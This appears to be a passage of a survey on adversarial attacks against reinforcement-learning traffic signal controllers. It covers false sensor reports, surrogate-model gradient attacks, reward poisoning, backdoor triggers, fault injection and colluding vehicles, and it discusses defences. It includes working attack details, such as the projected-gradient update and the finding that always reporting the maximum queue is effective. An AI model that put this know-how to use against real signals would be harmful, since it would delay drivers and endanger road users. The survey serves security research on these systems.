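*Adversarial Attacks and Defense in Deep Reinforcement Learning (DRL)-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (Haydari, Zhang and Chuah, 2021) tested the FGSM and JSMA attacks in the SUMO traffic simulator. *Towards Efficient and Secure Intelligent Transportation Services* (Haydari, 2024) describes the experiments in detail. A deep Q-network controlled a single intersection with four lanes on each approach. It received the number of vehicles and their average speed for each lane, 32 numbers in all, and chose among four phases. A second road network had four intersections in a two-by-two grid, each run by an advantage actor-critic controller that also received its neighbours' states and rewards.

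One vehicle entered the network each second, and each episode was one simulated hour. The attack began after 15 episodes and lasted for five. For FGSM, ε was 0.007, as in the original work on images. The attacker either had the controller's weights or trained a surrogate on slightly different traffic. The surrogate had the same number of layers as the controller but different activation functions and starting weights.

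| Attack | Total waiting time with the weights: one intersection / grid | With a surrogate: one intersection / grid |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | almost 10 times / almost 6 times | 9 times / 6 times |
| JSMA | almost 10 times / almost 6 times | 5 times / 3 times |

Before the attack, the learned signal at the single intersection performed only slightly worse than max-pressure control, and the learned signals on the grid had the lowest waiting time of all the methods tested. During the attack, the learned signals did worse than fixed-time, actuated and max-pressure control. Only the learned signals received false data, so the comparison shows how much their performance dropped but gives little evidence of whether older controllers would have coped better.

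The surrogate results matter most for security because few attackers would have the controller's weights. FGSM was almost as effective with a surrogate, while JSMA lost about half its effect. One likely reason is that FGSM needs only the direction in which to move each input, and most of these directions may be the same for two networks trained on similar traffic. JSMA also has to rank the inputs by importance, and the rankings can more easily differ between networks. A real attacker would probably do somewhat worse, since the surrogate had the same number of layers as the real controller and was trained in the same simulator.

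*Robustness analysis of discrete state-based reinforcement learning models in traffic signal control* (Xu et al., 2023) applied the Carlini–Wagner attack to learned signal controllers whose observations take discrete values, such as road cells marked as occupied or empty. Among the published attacks that Saleh and colleagues compare, it is the only one that requires the controller's weights. It also requires information about every approach, and it alters the controller's internal state rather than a message that a vehicle could send. The paper is more relevant to the history of the method than to the evidence on delay.

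Two attacks from 2024 did not use the controller's weights. *Promoting or Hindering* (Ren et al., 2024) altered the reward, which affects what a policy learns. *Stealthy Black-Box Attack With Dynamic Threshold Against MARL-Based Traffic Signal Control System* (Ren, Zhang et al., 2024) attacked networks of signals that learn together, a setting known as multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). To remain inconspicuous, the attacker intervened only a limited number of times, at critical moments when a wrong phase should reduce the total reward most. A threshold that changed over time determined which moments were critical.

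Choosing moments in this way is efficient only if the attacker can recognise them. Saleh and colleagues later tried a similar rule at the Cologne intersection, with an attacker who saw one approach and could only add invented vehicles to it. The attacker intervened when the surrogate's two best phases had close scores, which happened in only about 4% of decisions. The average wait was 5.2 seconds with ten invented vehicles per lane and 5.3 seconds with 20, the same as without an attack. This shows that a rule tuned on one controller may have no effect on another. It does not show that the original attack fails, because Saleh and colleagues did not adjust the threshold for their controller and tested one intersection instead of a network.

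The same experiment is a reason to be cautious about the FGSM results. A change of 0.007 can switch the phase only when the top two phases have nearly equal scores. The surrogate's scores were rarely that close at the Cologne intersection, while the controllers of Haydari and colleagues seem to have been close to switching very often. Their tenfold increase may therefore reflect how those networks were trained, and other learned signals could be less sensitive.

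### Could anyone really send these inputs?

Most of these attacks change inputs that no vehicle or roadside sender could change. FGSM is the clearest case, because at the single intersection the attacker has to alter all 32 inputs at every decision, including speeds and counts on approaches far from any one sender. The attacker also has to lower some counts, although a false message cannot remove a real car, and may have to change counts by fractions of a vehicle. Haydari accepts this and assumes the attacker has reached the "input gate", the point where data enters the controller.

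An attacker who can alter the controller's inputs may have easier options. If the policy receives its data inside the signal cabinet, an intruder there might be able to change the signal timing directly. The attacker might still prefer to alter the inputs because the signal would appear to be working normally, or because the data comes from an outside server that is easier to reach than the cabinet.

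JSMA is closer to something vehicles could do, and Haydari proposes compromised or Sybil vehicles as the source of the false data. But Haydari, Zhang and Chuah (2022), in *Improving Security and User Privacy in Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers (TSC)*, report that the attacker had to change at least 40% of the inputs, which is 13 of the 32 at the single intersection. One approach supplies only eight, so the attacker would need false data from at least two approaches. The thesis also gives a figure of 10% for the single intersection, or about three inputs, which a sender on one approach might manage. How feasible the attack is depends heavily on which figure is right.

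At the Cologne intersection, Saleh and colleagues gave an attacker the controller's weights and let it change the inputs by up to the equivalent of ten vehicles per lane. When the attacker could raise or lower every input, the average wait rose from 5.2 to 56.4 seconds. When the same attacker could only add vehicles to one approach, the wait rose to 17.0 seconds. This restriction prevents most of the damage, but the wait is still more than three times as long as normal, and researchers now study attacks limited to invented vehicles as a separate topic.

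Li, Zhu and Feng's recent paper, *Learning Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Systems Under Cooperative Perception*, also assumes an attacker with less knowledge, who does not know the controller's weights. They used reinforcement learning to train the attacker. In cooperative perception, connected vehicles share what their own sensors detect, so one vehicle can report others that do not broadcast. The attack was effective against a learned signal controller whose observation included the number of vehicles on each segment of road.

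### Poisoned rewards and hidden triggers

An attacker who can interfere with training can change the policy itself, most directly through reward poisoning. The policy learns from the reward which phases are good, so a false reward trains it to choose the wrong phases even if every observation is correct.

In the Q-value example from the first section, training raised the estimate from 3.0 towards 3.27 after a reward of 0.50. If an attacker replaces that reward with −0.50, the target becomes 2.27 and training lowers the estimate instead. After enough false rewards, the controller avoids a phase that actually clears the queues.

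Poisoning that constantly makes traffic worse should show up in testing. A backdoor is harder to find because the policy behaves normally until it receives a particular pattern, called the trigger. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) describes two aims for the attacker. The first is to maximize π⁺(δ(s), a⁺), the probability that the poisoned policy π⁺ takes the attacker's chosen action a⁺ when it receives δ(s), the observation s with the trigger added. The second is to keep the poisoned policy's expected return on ordinary observations as close as possible to that of a clean policy.

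Earlier backdoor attacks used fixed rewards. The attacker adds the trigger to a small share of the training observations, then sets the reward to +c if the policy chooses the target action a⁺ and to −c otherwise. Rathbun and colleagues proved that this can fail however large c is. Another action may lead to later rewards that outweigh the bonus. The policy may also learn to choose worse actions in ordinary states so that it can collect the bonus more often, which harms its normal performance.

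Their own attack adapts the reward to what follows. When the trigger is present, the attacker sets the reward to

1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′),

where the first term is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, and V(s′) is the value of the next state. The return is the reward plus γV(s′), so the future cancels out and only the first term remains. The target action is then always worth 1 and every other action 0, whatever happens next. A second correction, on steps that lead into a triggered state, keeps the values of ordinary states unchanged.

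Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack on tasks including robot navigation, video games, simulated driving and stock trading, and it worked when they poisoned less than 0.05% of the training data. At that rate, an attacker would change fewer than 50 of the 100,000 decisions the Cologne controller learned from. Nobody has shown that so few changes would be enough for a traffic signal. The attacker must also be able to alter both observations and rewards on the computer that trains the policy.

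*Backdoor attacks against deep reinforcement learning based traffic signal control systems* (2023) presents the first backdoor in a reinforcement-learning traffic signal. The attacker triggers it by driving in a special way, which makes the signal take only that vehicle's waiting time into account. The backdoor had a negligible effect on normal operation.

On the road, such an attacker would not have to forge messages or break into any system. The car would be real and its reports true, so signatures and checks on vehicle positions would not detect the attack. However, the attack would work only if the controller's inputs showed the car's behaviour. A policy that receives only queue lengths and the first vehicle's wait could hardly detect one car's driving style, but one that receives individual positions and speeds might.

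Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Stop-and-Go*, had already put a similar backdoor in a policy that drives one automated car to smooth out traffic jams on a simulated circuit. The triggers were combinations of positions and speeds of the surrounding cars, which a malicious driver could partly control. When a trigger appeared, the automated car caused congestion or crashed into the car in front. Without a trigger, the backdoor reduced the total reward by at most 1%.

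Wang and colleagues chose triggers that resembled ordinary traffic so that the poisoned training data would not stand out. Rathbun and colleagues' proof assumes that triggers never occur in normal operation, although they note that very rare ones also work. If the trigger for a traffic signal were a common manoeuvre, normal traffic would set off the backdoor by accident and might expose it, but a very strange manoeuvre could stand out in the training data.

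### A fault in the computation

False values can also arise inside the computer. Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, disturbed the power supply of a small chip while it controlled a simulated intersection. The controller had two phases and stored its Q-values in a table of 512 cells, which it kept updating as traffic passed. The disturbance could corrupt the result of an update even though the traffic data was correct.

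The researchers stopped the attack as soon as one cell contained the value infinity. The accumulated waiting time rose 148-fold, from about 133 to about 19,500 seconds, and did not recover during the next 100 simulated episodes. Each update keeps part of the old Q-value, so an infinite value never fades. It also spreads, because each update uses the best Q-value in the next state. About 20 cells eventually held infinite values, enough to cover the states that the jammed intersection kept returning to. A finite error is less dangerous because it shrinks with each update. At this controller's learning rate of 0.1, about a tenth of the original error remains after a cell has been updated 22 times.

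When the researchers froze the table and disturbed only the choice of phase, they could not reliably force a wrong phase. In one set of tests, 99% to 100% of attempts crashed the chip. They also kept three copies of the table and corrected each updated cell by majority vote. Of 200 attempts to insert a fault, 128 halted the chip and 72 succeeded, and the vote repaired all 72 faults. The method cannot correct a false reward, because all three copies use the same one.

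The attack requires physical access, and the researchers also had the chip indicate the right moment to attack, which a normal device would not do. Someone at the signal cabinet could interfere more easily in other ways. The experiment is more useful as a warning about traffic signals that keep learning, since a single bad value can keep doing harm after the attacker has left.

### Which attacks need a signal that keeps learning?

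Many designs freeze the policy before it controls traffic. This blocks some of the attacks but not others.

| Attack | When the attacker needs access | Can it start after the policy is frozen? |
|---|---|---|
| False observations | While the signal is operating | Yes |
| Reward poisoning | During learning | No |
| Backdoor | During learning, then on the road to set off the trigger | No, but an existing backdoor still works |
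| Fault in a Q-value update | During learning, at the device | No |

If the policy is frozen, the harm from false observations should end soon after the false data stops, once the extra queues have cleared, but it can last longer if the controller is still learning. In the experiments of Haydari and colleagues, waiting times returned to normal immediately after the JSMA attack but took about five simulated hours to do so after the FGSM attack. Haydari's thesis does not explain the difference. The controllers may have kept learning during the attack and then had to unlearn what the false data taught them.

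If the controller keeps learning, false observations would also corrupt its reward, because a signal on a street has to calculate its reward from the same sensors and reports. With the Cologne reward formula, 20 invented vehicles that disappear during a green would add 20/40 = 0.50 to the reward, as much as the controller received for serving six real vehicles in the first section's example. Their sudden appearance would lower the reward by the same amount, but the controller would attribute that drop to whichever phase it had chosen just before. It could gradually learn to favour the attacker's approach, and the preference might remain after the false reports stopped.

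A frozen policy may no longer suit the traffic as it changes over the years. But if engineers retrain the policy on data recorded at the intersection, they also train it on any false reports in that data.

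## How much harm can one false reporter do?

A single vehicle or roadside transmitter can send false reports about the road it is on, though it usually can't reach the controller's inputs or its training. Saleh and colleagues measured the effect of such reports on a learned signal in their simulation of the Cologne intersection. With ten invented vehicles per lane, the average wait almost tripled, and with twenty it was five times as long. Drivers on the other approaches bore nearly all the extra delay. The attacker did not need to know anything about the controller, because always reporting the longest allowed queue did at least as much harm as a calculated report.

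### How the attacker calculates a false report

The attacker is on the northern approach and sees four of the controller's 16 inputs: the queue and the first vehicle's wait in each of the two northern lanes. The attacker also sees which phase the signal chooses. In the worked example from the first section, the attacker would record 0.075, 0.25, 0 and 0, and the phase "north–south straight ahead".

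The attacker collects such records from two simulated runs of normal traffic, then trains a surrogate to predict the phase from these four numbers, with zeros in place of the other 12 inputs. This surrogate predicted the right phase 79% of the time, compared with 99% for one that received all 16 inputs.

The attacker then uses the surrogate to work out a false report for each decision. The method, projected gradient ascent, is a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method from the previous section. The attacker starts with no invented vehicles and repeats this step ten times:

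δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇J), 0, ε).

Here δ is the number of invented vehicles in each northern lane, divided by 40, and α is the size of one step. J measures how well the false report serves the attacker's aim, and its gradient ∇J shows whether adding vehicles to a lane would raise J. The "projection" is the clipping step, which sets any value below zero to zero and any value above the budget ε to ε.

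To disrupt traffic, the attacker uses

J = −log π̂(a | o + δ),

where o is the attacker's view of the true traffic, a is the phase the surrogate would choose on honest data, and π̂ is the probability the surrogate gives that phase after the false report. The score rises as the honest choice becomes less likely. An attacker who wants a green light instead uses the logarithm of the total probability of all phases that serve the northern approach.

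The attacker runs the whole calculation, including the gradients, on the surrogate, so the attack works only if the real controller reacts to the false report in a similar way. The attacker also considers only the next decision and does not plan for how the queues will develop.

### What happened at the Cologne intersection

Saleh and colleagues tested several ways of choosing the false report, all with the same controller and the same limits. They ran each one eight times with different random traffic. The table gives the real vehicles' average waits in seconds.

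| False report | Average wait, up to 10 invented vehicles per lane | Average wait, up to 20 per lane | Attacker's approach / other approaches, up to 10 per lane | Decisions attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 5.3 | 2.2 / 3.2 | none |
| Surrogate with projected gradient | 15.4 | 27.2 | 1.7 / 14.8 | 77% |
| Surrogate with saliency map (JSMA) | 15.2 | 27.7 | 1.7 / 14.7 | 76% |
| Always the maximum | 17.5 | 28.4 | 2.1 / 18.3 | 100% |
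| Random amounts | 9.8 | 16.2 | 1.1 / 9.2 | 100% |

The average wait covers every vehicle in the simulated network, but the separate figures for each approach cover only vehicles in the eight signal-controlled lanes. The 5.3-second average without an attack is therefore not an average of 2.2 and 3.2 seconds.

The false queue harmed the other approaches by taking their green time. Without an attack, the northern approach had a green light 46% of the time. This rose to 66% with ten invented vehicles per lane and 72% with twenty.

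The false reports made the signal switch less often, so extra time on yellow does not explain the harm. The controller changed phase at 82% of decisions without an attack, 54% with ten invented vehicles per lane and 42% with twenty. Since each change takes three of the ten seconds between decisions, the share of time spent on yellow fell from 25% to 16% and then 13%. This left more green time overall, but too much of it went to the wrong road.

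The 14.8-second figure for the "other approaches" is an average across three roads. Traffic from the south can share some greens with traffic from the north, while traffic from the east and west has to stop during those greens. Drivers on the crossing road may therefore have waited longer than the average.

The attacker's approach gained only half a second per vehicle, because drivers there had been waiting just 2.2 seconds. The other approaches lost 11.6 seconds. At this intersection, the attack would be much more useful to someone who wanted to cause delay than to a driver in a hurry. It would also be easy to notice, because anyone measuring waiting times would see that they had tripled.

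Even with twenty invented vehicles per lane, the learned signal kept the average wait below the fixed-time plan's 38.9 seconds, although that plan was probably poor.

### Why reporting the maximum is enough

The attacker can change only two numbers, and can only raise them. If a longer queue attracts more green time, the attacker does not need a surrogate to know which way to move them. With a limit of ten vehicles, each upward step of the projected-gradient method adds 1.5 vehicles to a lane. If every step is upward, the lane reaches the limit at the seventh step and stays there, so the calculation produces the same report as simply sending the maximum.

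The invented scoring formula from the previous section shows why a constant false queue is so effective. In that formula, ten extra vehicles in the east add 10 × 10/40 = 2.5 points to the east–west phase. To offset this through waiting alone, the first vehicles in the north and south would each have to wait 50 seconds longer, because 5 × (50/200 + 50/200) = 2.5. The false vehicles never leave and so keep attracting green, unlike a real queue, which means the other approaches face the same handicap at every decision.

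Always reporting the maximum even produced a slightly longer average wait than the surrogate did, 17.5 seconds against 15.4 at the lower limit. This may be because the disruptive attacker tries to make the controller choose a different phase than it would with honest data, and a different phase is not always much worse. The maximum rule's results varied more from run to run, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

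Saleh and colleagues describe random inflation as a failure, but it still raised the average wait from 5.3 to 9.8 seconds. It may have done less harm than the maximum rule mostly because it usually added fewer vehicles. If the random amounts averaged half the limit, a limit of twenty would add about ten invented vehicles per lane. That limit produced a wait of 16.2 seconds, close to the 17.5 seconds caused by always adding ten.

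Seeing more of the traffic did not help the attacker much either. At the lower limit, the average wait was 16.7 seconds with a surrogate trained on all four approaches and 15.4 seconds for the attacker who saw only one. At the higher limit, the waits were 26.7 and 27.2 seconds. Over 16 runs, Saleh and colleagues could not confirm that the two attackers were equivalent to within 2 seconds, so they call the results comparable rather than equal.

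Knowing the controller's weights also added little. In the ten runs, adding false vehicles to one approach raised the average wait to 17.0 seconds when the attacker had the weights and to 16.4 seconds when the attacker used the surrogate, a difference that could be due to chance. The weights mattered only when the attacker could change every input, and the average wait then rose to 56.4 seconds.

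A limit of 0.25 on the controller's scale allows a change of ten vehicles or 50 seconds of waiting time. An attacker with access to every input could therefore make a crowded approach look empty and a long wait look short, and use the controller's weights to find the most harmful combination of changes. A sender who can only report extra vehicles on one road cannot combine changes in this way.

These results mean that a city would gain little protection from keeping the controller's weights secret or hiding the traffic on other approaches. To train a surrogate, the attacker has to know the phase of the whole intersection, which a driver who sees only the lights facing one approach might have to guess. An attacker who always reports the maximum does not need to know the phase.

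Saleh and colleagues still see two uses for the surrogate. It lets the attacker send false reports at 77% of decisions instead of all of them, and choose between causing delay and getting a green light. The evidence for the second use is weak, because they report only one split of waiting times between the approaches and do not compare the two aims. In their table, the attacker's own approach had its shortest wait, 1.1 seconds, under random inflation, which is not designed for either aim.

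### How far the Cologne result can be trusted

The controller in the main results seems to have been unusually easy to mislead. Saleh and colleagues also trained five controllers by the same method, with different random starting points, and attacked each with up to ten invented vehicles per lane. The attack raised the average wait across the five by 6.5 seconds, from 5.4 to 11.9, and individual results under attack ranged from 10.0 to 13.3. In the main results, the attack raised the average wait by 10.1 seconds, to 15.4.

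However, Saleh and colleagues contradict themselves about this test. They give detailed figures for five controllers, but in their list of limitations they write that all their results come from a single trained controller and that they have left others for later work. Given how detailed the figures are, the limitation is probably left over from an earlier draft, but a reader cannot be sure.

The paper has a similar contradiction about the attacker's gain. According to the main text, waits on each approach without an attack have not yet been measured, but a figure caption gives 2.2 seconds for the attacker's approach and 3.2 for the others, based on 16 runs. Another result supports the caption. The nearly harmless attack, which intervened at only 4% of decisions, left waits of 2.0 and 3.3 seconds, which should be close to the normal values.

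The attack also worked when traffic was 20% lighter or 20% heavier. With up to twenty invented vehicles per lane, the average wait rose from 2.9 to 20.9 seconds in light traffic and from 8.3 to 26.3 seconds in heavy traffic. The attack added 18 seconds in both cases, but the relative increase was larger in light traffic, a factor of 7.1 compared with 3.2, because drivers normally wait less when the roads are quiet.

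These results all come from one intersection with no defence. The simulated controller accepted every report and had no detector to compare it with. Even a simple check might have caught the cruder attack, because the attacker kept adding vehicles to the count during green lights, when a real queue would shrink. The results could also depend on which approach road the attacker uses, because taking green time from a busy road delays more people than taking it from a quiet one.

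### A fake vehicle that reports other vehicles

If a signal counts individual vehicles, an attacker normally needs a separate identity for each fake vehicle. Cooperative perception, in which connected vehicles share what their sensors detect, could remove this requirement, because one sender can report several other vehicles under a single identity.

In work in progress published in 2025, Li and colleagues at Purdue University simulated an attack in which the attacker invents one connected vehicle and a group of other vehicles that the invented vehicle claims to detect. The attack increased average vehicle delay by 62.5%.

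The learned signal received the vehicle count for each segment of road, a measure of the vehicles' speeds, the current phase and how long that phase had lasted. It could keep the current phase or move to the next one in a fixed order. Its training rewarded low delay and penalised frequent changes of phase.

The attacking program learned through a version of proximal policy optimisation that makes two kinds of choice at once: which approach to put the fake vehicle on, and how many detected vehicles to report on each segment, as a share of the maximum. With a maximum of five, for example, a share of 0.6 means reporting three vehicles. According to a poster by Li and colleagues, the program's reward increased with the total delay it caused, and each fake vehicle reduced it. The program was therefore trained to cause a lot of delay with few vehicles, whereas the attacker at the Cologne intersection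 could use the whole budget without penalty.

Unlike the attacker in Cologne, this one received the same traffic data as the signal, from every approach. A driver would not normally have all this data, although a vehicle in a cooperative system might receive much of it from other vehicles.

The 62.5% increase in delay is hard to compare with the near-tripling of waiting time in Cologne, because delay normally includes time lost to slow driving, while the Cologne figure counts only time spent standing still. Waits at the Cologne signal were also so short before the attack that an extra ten seconds nearly tripled them. The fixed order of phases may have given the Purdue signal some protection, because the attacker could make it hold a green or move on early but not jump straight to a chosen approach.

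At the Cologne intersection, the simplest rule did as well as the calculated ones. Comparing the learned strategy with a fake vehicle that always claims to detect as many others as possible would therefore help show how much of the 62.5% depends on learning.

### Attackers that learn, and signals that don't

In two earlier studies the attacker used reinforcement learning but the signal did not. The first is Arabi, Halabi and Zulkernine's *Reinforcement Learning-driven Attack on Road Traffic Signal Controllers* (2021), in which a trained program sent fake vehicles towards an actuated signal. Irfan, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning based Cyberattack Model for Adaptive Traffic Signal Controller*, describe the attack as highly effective at increasing total waiting time, but they point out that the simulated fake vehicles took up space on the road, so real drivers could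 get stuck behind them. In reality a fake vehicle is only a radio message and cannot block traffic, so some of the extra waiting time may have come from a flaw in the simulation.

Irfan and colleagues tried to correct this in their own attack. They removed each fake vehicle from the simulation as soon as it braked harder than about 1 metre per second squared, which normally means it is slowing for a red light or a vehicle ahead. In a comparison attack without this correction, traffic going straight ahead waited longer. They attribute at least part of the difference to real vehicles queuing behind fake ones.

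Every five seconds, the signal calculated the average wait for each movement and gave green to the pair with the highest average. Before the attack, the average wait was below 10 seconds per vehicle on every movement.

The attacker was a deep Q-network that received the number of vehicles on each approach, the current phase and the time remaining in it. At each step of the simulation it chose one of 11 actions. It could do nothing, add one vehicle to a straight-ahead or left-turn movement, or add one vehicle to each of two opposite approaches. Its reward was

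reward = total waiting time − 0.2 × A,

where A is the number of the chosen action, from 0 to 10. The second term is meant to represent the cost of sending fake vehicles, but it depends on the order in which the researchers listed the actions. Action 5 adds two vehicles and costs 1.0, while action 10 adds one and costs 2.0. The program's preference for some actions over others may partly reflect this numbering.

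After 11 training runs of 1,000 steps each, the total waiting time had levelled off well above its starting point. Waits rose on all four approaches. Irfan and colleagues graph the results for each movement but give no overall percentage, so the effect is hard to compare with other studies. The program added about 1,000 fake vehicles per run, or roughly one per step. It never added more than two at a time, but if messages had to be signed, a single sender would still need a very large supply of identities to do this.

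The signal's rule suggests that these fake vehicles worked in the opposite way to those in Cologne. A fake vehicle that disappears when it brakes hard has usually not stopped, so it adds a waiting time of zero to its road's average. Suppose four real vehicles on one road have each waited 40 seconds, and those on the crossing road have waited 30 seconds on average. The first road should get the green. If the attacker adds two moving fake vehicles to it, its average falls to 160/6 = 26.7 seconds and the crossing road gets the green instead.

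At a signal like this, someone who exaggerated the traffic on their own approach could end up waiting longer. Simply exaggerating traffic is therefore enough only where a longer reported queue gets more green time, as it did in Cologne. Against other designs, the attacker would have to know the signal's rule or learn by trial and error which false reports work. Irfan and colleagues proposed testing their attack on learned signals as a next step.

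### False reports across several intersections

*A Semi-Black-Box Approach for Falsified Trajectory Injection Attack Against Network Signal Control* (Liu, Yu, Su and Ma, 2025) describes another recent attack, this one on a network of signals. It uses a surrogate to design false vehicle trajectories (records of a vehicle's position over time). According to Saleh and colleagues, the attacker does not need the controllers' weights, and a real sender could transmit the false data. However, the attack requires several senders and information from more than one approach, so a single reporter could not carry it out.

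Saleh and colleagues group this attack with attacks on learned signals, but their grouping is not enough to establish what kind of signal it was. They also describe the attack by Irfan and colleagues as one on traffic controlled by reinforcement learning, although only the attacker in that study used reinforcement learning.

For the saliency-map row in the table above, Saleh and colleagues simplified Liu and co-authors' method for choosing which inputs to change and applied it to one approach of the Cologne intersection. The result of 15.2 seconds shows that the choice of calculation made little difference there, but it doesn't measure how much delay the original attack causes across a network.

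A false report could do more harm in a network than at a single intersection, because a queue at one signal can block the next and neighbouring signals may share data. But neighbours with accurate data might limit the damage. Stern and Kiani found that their four learned signals in Hennepin County performed worse as the attack grew stronger, but the attack gave false counts to all four at once. Saleh and colleagues left connected intersections for future work.

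## Can vehicles cheat the signal to save themselves time?

In a simulation of Monaco, a small group of vehicles that exaggerated their numbers cut their own waiting at reinforcement-learning signals by more than 90%, while everyone else waited much longer. Always claiming to be ten vehicles worked almost as well as a trained method. Each cheater benefits less as more drivers cheat, but each driver still has a reason to join in. Economists and engineers have designed intersection rules that make honesty the best choice, but nobody appears to have tested one with a reinforcement-learning signal.

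### Thirty colluding vehicles in Monaco

The false queue in Cologne saved drivers on the attacker's own approach only half a second each, partly because they had hardly been waiting before the attack. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control Systems* (preprint 2021, journal version 2023), Qu, Tang and Ma studied vehicles with more to gain.

The simulated network had 30 signals, each with its own agent. The agents learned by MA2C, a multi-agent actor-critic method in which each agent also receives information from its neighbours. Of the 493 vehicles, 30 colluded. Each colluder was a real vehicle on a real trip, but it could report itself as up to ten vehicles, and the signals accepted the reported number.

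The colluders chose what to report with a program called CollusionVeh, which has three parts. An encoder, shared by the whole group, condenses the traffic situation into a short list of numbers. Each vehicle has its own network, the "vehicle interpreter", which calculates from this list how many vehicles to report. A communication step lets the colluders exchange information, so that one vehicle's report can take account of the others. Training rewards the group for shortening its own travel time and does not penalize it for delaying other drivers.

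| Average per vehicle | Without collusion | With trained collusion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders' wait | 15.33 s | 1.15 s | −92.5% |
| Colluders' travel time | 83.26 s | 69.07 s | −17.0% |
| Other vehicles' wait | 25.31 s | 40.93 s | +61.7% |

Qu and colleagues state that the other vehicles' waiting time rose by 62.7%, but the averages they report work out to 61.7%. The difference matters little because the results varied widely from run to run, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

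On average, each colluder's waiting time and travel time both fell by about 14.2 seconds, so nearly all of the gain came from waiting less. Together, the 30 colluders saved about 425 seconds, while the other 463 vehicles lost about 7,230 seconds, or roughly 17 times as much.

The colluders already had shorter waits than the others before they began to cheat, perhaps because they drove different routes. The fair comparison is therefore between each group's waits with and without collusion, as in the table, not between the two groups.

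A colluder's false count travels with it, unlike the standing false queue in Cologne. The nine extra vehicles appear in a signal's count when the real car arrives and disappear when it leaves, which makes this kind of false data much more useful to a driver who wants to save time.

### How much did the training add?

Qu and colleagues estimate that learning the attack on real roads could take a year. If that were the main obstacle, a city could protect itself by retraining its signals every few months, so the colluders would have to keep starting over.

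But the colluders hardly need to learn anything. When every colluder always reported ten vehicles, their average wait fell to 1.95 seconds. This achieved 94% of the trained program's saving without an encoder, communication or practice. The year of learning would save each driver another 0.8 seconds. Colluders who wanted that extra saving could also try training in a simulator, as the researchers did, but the result would depend on how well the simulated signals matched the real ones.

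The crude rule works for the same reason as in Cologne. It could fail at a signal with a different rule, such as the one Irfan and colleagues attacked.

The researchers' diagnosis is more reliable than their time estimate. They attribute the weakness to controllers that fully "trust" the information vehicles send. A city acting on this diagnosis would check or limit that information rather than rely on the attack being hard to learn.

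### What happens when everyone does it

Qu and colleagues found that the benefit of colluding falls as the group grows. A green for one road is a red for the road that crosses it, so two colluders who meet at a crossing cannot both go first. These conflicts become more common as more vehicles collude. If 6% of vehicles collude, as in the Monaco simulation, and are spread evenly through traffic, a queue of five vehicles on the crossing road has a 27% chance of containing at least one colluder. If 30% collude, the chance is 83%.

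In an invented example, a northern and an eastern road meet at a signal. In one round, six vehicles are waiting in the north and three in the east. In the next round, the numbers are reversed. The signal gives the first green to the road with the longer reported queue, and everyone there gets through while the drivers on the other road wait ten more seconds. If the reported queues are equal, it chooses a road at random. It treats any count above 12 as 12, the most vehicles that fit on either road.

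When every vehicle reports truthfully, the busier road always goes first. Over the two rounds, three of the nine vehicles on each road wait ten seconds, so the average wait is 3.3 seconds.

Now one driver in each northern queue claims to be ten vehicles. The northern count becomes 15 in the first round and 12 in the second, and the signal treats both as 12. The northern road always goes first, so nobody there waits, while everyone in the east waits ten seconds.

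If one driver in each eastern queue does the same, the signal receives 12 for both roads in both rounds and has to choose at random. Drivers on both roads then wait five seconds on average, longer than when everyone was honest.

| Average wait in the north / in the east | East honest | East inflates |
|---|---|---|
| North honest | 3.3 s / 3.3 s | 10 s / 0 s |
| North inflates | 0 s / 10 s | 5 s / 5 s |

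Northern drivers wait less if one of them inflates the count. Their wait falls from 3.3 seconds to 0 if the eastern drivers report honestly, and from 10 seconds to 5 if an eastern driver also inflates the count. The same is true in the east, so drivers on both roads end up inflating their counts, although both groups would wait less if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The total delay per round rises from 30 vehicle-seconds to 45, because the counts no longer show which road is busier.

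Even without the limit of 12, lying could make the counts useless. One liar on each road would produce counts of 15 and 12, and the busier road would still go first. But two liars in the shorter queue would raise its count to 21, putting it first. The counts would then depend more on the number of liars than on the number of vehicles. Engineers could divide by ten if every driver claimed to be ten vehicles, but they cannot correct for an unknown mixture of honest and dishonest drivers.

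### Making a false report cost something

The simplest fix for the Monaco attack is to count each credential as one vehicle, so a driver would need ten credentials to appear as ten vehicles. This limit does not work with cooperative perception, where vehicles legitimately report other vehicles.

A city could instead penalize false reports. In the example above, lying saves 3.3 seconds while everyone else is honest, so any penalty equivalent to more than 3.3 seconds of waiting is enough to deter it. Once drivers on the other road are lying, going back to honesty adds five seconds, so the penalty has to exceed five. A penalty equivalent to four seconds would keep honest drivers honest but would not restore honesty where cheating was already normal. A smaller penalty is therefore enough if the city introduces it before cheating spreads.

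A fine has to be large enough to make up for the false reports that go undetected. If the authorities catch one false report in a hundred, the fine must be worth more than 500 seconds of waiting to outweigh a gain of five seconds. If a driver's time is worth ten dollars an hour, that is only $1.39. Setting the fine would be easy, but it would be much harder to prove that a report was false and connect it to a driver, because vehicles change certificates to protect their privacy. The authorities would also need to avoid fining people whose equipment is faulty.

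*Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (Censi et al., 2019) describes a system in which vehicles exchange credits called karma instead of money. Each vehicle starts with some karma and gives some to other vehicles when it wants priority, so the total in the network stays constant. Drivers who give way earn karma that they can use to go first later. A driver who constantly claimed to be in a hurry would soon run out.

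*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) reports an experiment in which people repeatedly met in pairs and bid karma for a single resource, with an urgency that changed from round to round. Among those who took an active part, almost all did better with karma and hardly any did worse. Their main mistake was to bid too much when little was at stake. A karma system for traffic may therefore work tolerably well even if drivers do not bid perfectly.

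Karma would not stop Sybil vehicles by itself. If every new identity receives a starting balance, someone who creates ten identities gets ten balances to spend. Karma can limit how much priority each vehicle gets only if the system reliably links accounts to real vehicles.

### Ignoring what drivers can misstate

A signal can also remove the incentive to cheat by basing its decision on something the driver cannot change. Yen, Ghosal and Zhang (2018) tested this in *Falsified Data Attack on Backpressure-based Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, using backpressure control, which does not learn and is closely related to max-pressure control. One version gives green according to queue lengths, and another according to how long the first vehicle in each queue has waited.

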